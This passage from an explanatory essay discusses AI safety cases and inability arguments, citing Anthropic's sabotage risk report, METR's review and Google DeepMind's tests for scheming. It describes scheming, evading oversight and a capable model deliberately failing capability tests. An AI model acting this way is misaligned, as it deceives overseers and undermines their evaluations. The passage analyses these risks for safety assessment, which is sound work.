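A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. It breaks a main claim into smaller claims that would together establish it, and gives evidence for each. Anthropic's eight claims about misalignment have this structure.

In an earlier exercise, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, argued that the company's deployed models as of summer 2025 posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of misaligned actions that would contribute substantially to a catastrophe. They wrote the report as practice for later obligations and published it with an internal review and one from METR. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that the argument also applied to future models within a specified scope. When the scope is stated, readers can see when a developer has to make the argument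 again.

The simplest safety case is an inability argument, which claims that an AI model can't do something that the harm requires. For step 2 of the ransomware example, the developer might argue like this:

1. The AI model can't take over any of the test networks.
2. The test networks are no harder to take over than real companies' networks.
3. The testers got the best out of the model, and it did not fail on purpose.
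4. Therefore the model can't take over a real company's network for a criminal group.

If the argument holds, the developer doesn't need to know how many criminals would use the model for this step. The third claim is usually the hardest to support.

In 2025, Google DeepMind made an inability argument about scheming, which is when an AI model pursues its own goals while hiding this from the people who oversee it. Its researchers reasoned that successful scheming requires both stealth (the ability to get around oversight) and situational awareness (an understanding of the model's own circumstances). They built five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, and argued that a model that fails them is almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by scheming in real use. None of the frontier models they tested showed concerning levels of either ability.

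Arguing that an AI model is unable to scheme avoids having to estimate how likely it is to *want* to, which nobody knows how to measure well. But a model that could scheme might also have a reason to fail the tests. Suppose such a model would fail on purpose half of the time, and a model without the ability always fails. A failure then has a likelihood ratio of 0.5, so it only halves the odds that the model can scheme. Running all sixteen tests would not help much, because one decision to fail on purpose would affect all of them. The argument is strongest for models that are clearly too weak to make such a decision, and those become rarer as AI improves. Anthropic's Claim 1 is also an inability argument, and the company acknowledges that the relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

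### Can a safety case replace a risk model?

The case for replacing risk models with written arguments is strongest where there are no data. Nobody has a record of AI models sabotaging safety research from which to estimate a rate, so a figure such as 0.9% would mostly reflect the analyst's guesses. In a written argument, reviewers can see those guesses and challenge a particular claim, as METR did when it concluded that Anthropic had not supported its February verdict on R&D. A simulation whose result depends on dozens of distributions is harder to challenge.

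"Acceptably safe" has no clear meaning without a risk tolerance, and checking a safety case against that tolerance requires an estimate of the risk. A safety case also has no rule for how much less confident to be when new evidence weakens one of its claims. Readers who find every claim convincing may not notice how small doubts add up. If an argument needs eight claims to be true and each has an independent 90% chance, the chance that all of them are true is only 43%. At 99% each, it is 92%.

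The defender of the safety case can reply that one false claim rarely leads to catastrophe, because the other claims may still hold. In Anthropic's argument, the company might catch a misaligned AI even if it was wrong to think misalignment unlikely. But the remaining protection depends on how likely the claims are to fail together, and estimating that requires a risk model.

Whether to use a safety case or an estimate of yearly harm probably depends on the threat. For loss of control, the numbers are mostly guesses, so a safety case with a rough probability for each claim seems to reflect the uncertainty better than a precise estimate of harm. For cyberattacks, analysts have some data on attackers and losses, and it is getting harder to argue that models are incapable of carrying out attacks. OpenAI can no longer argue that GPT-6 Astra is unable to attack well-protected systems, so any case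 for its safety has to rest on how many people try to misuse it, how often the protections stop them and how much damage the rest can do.
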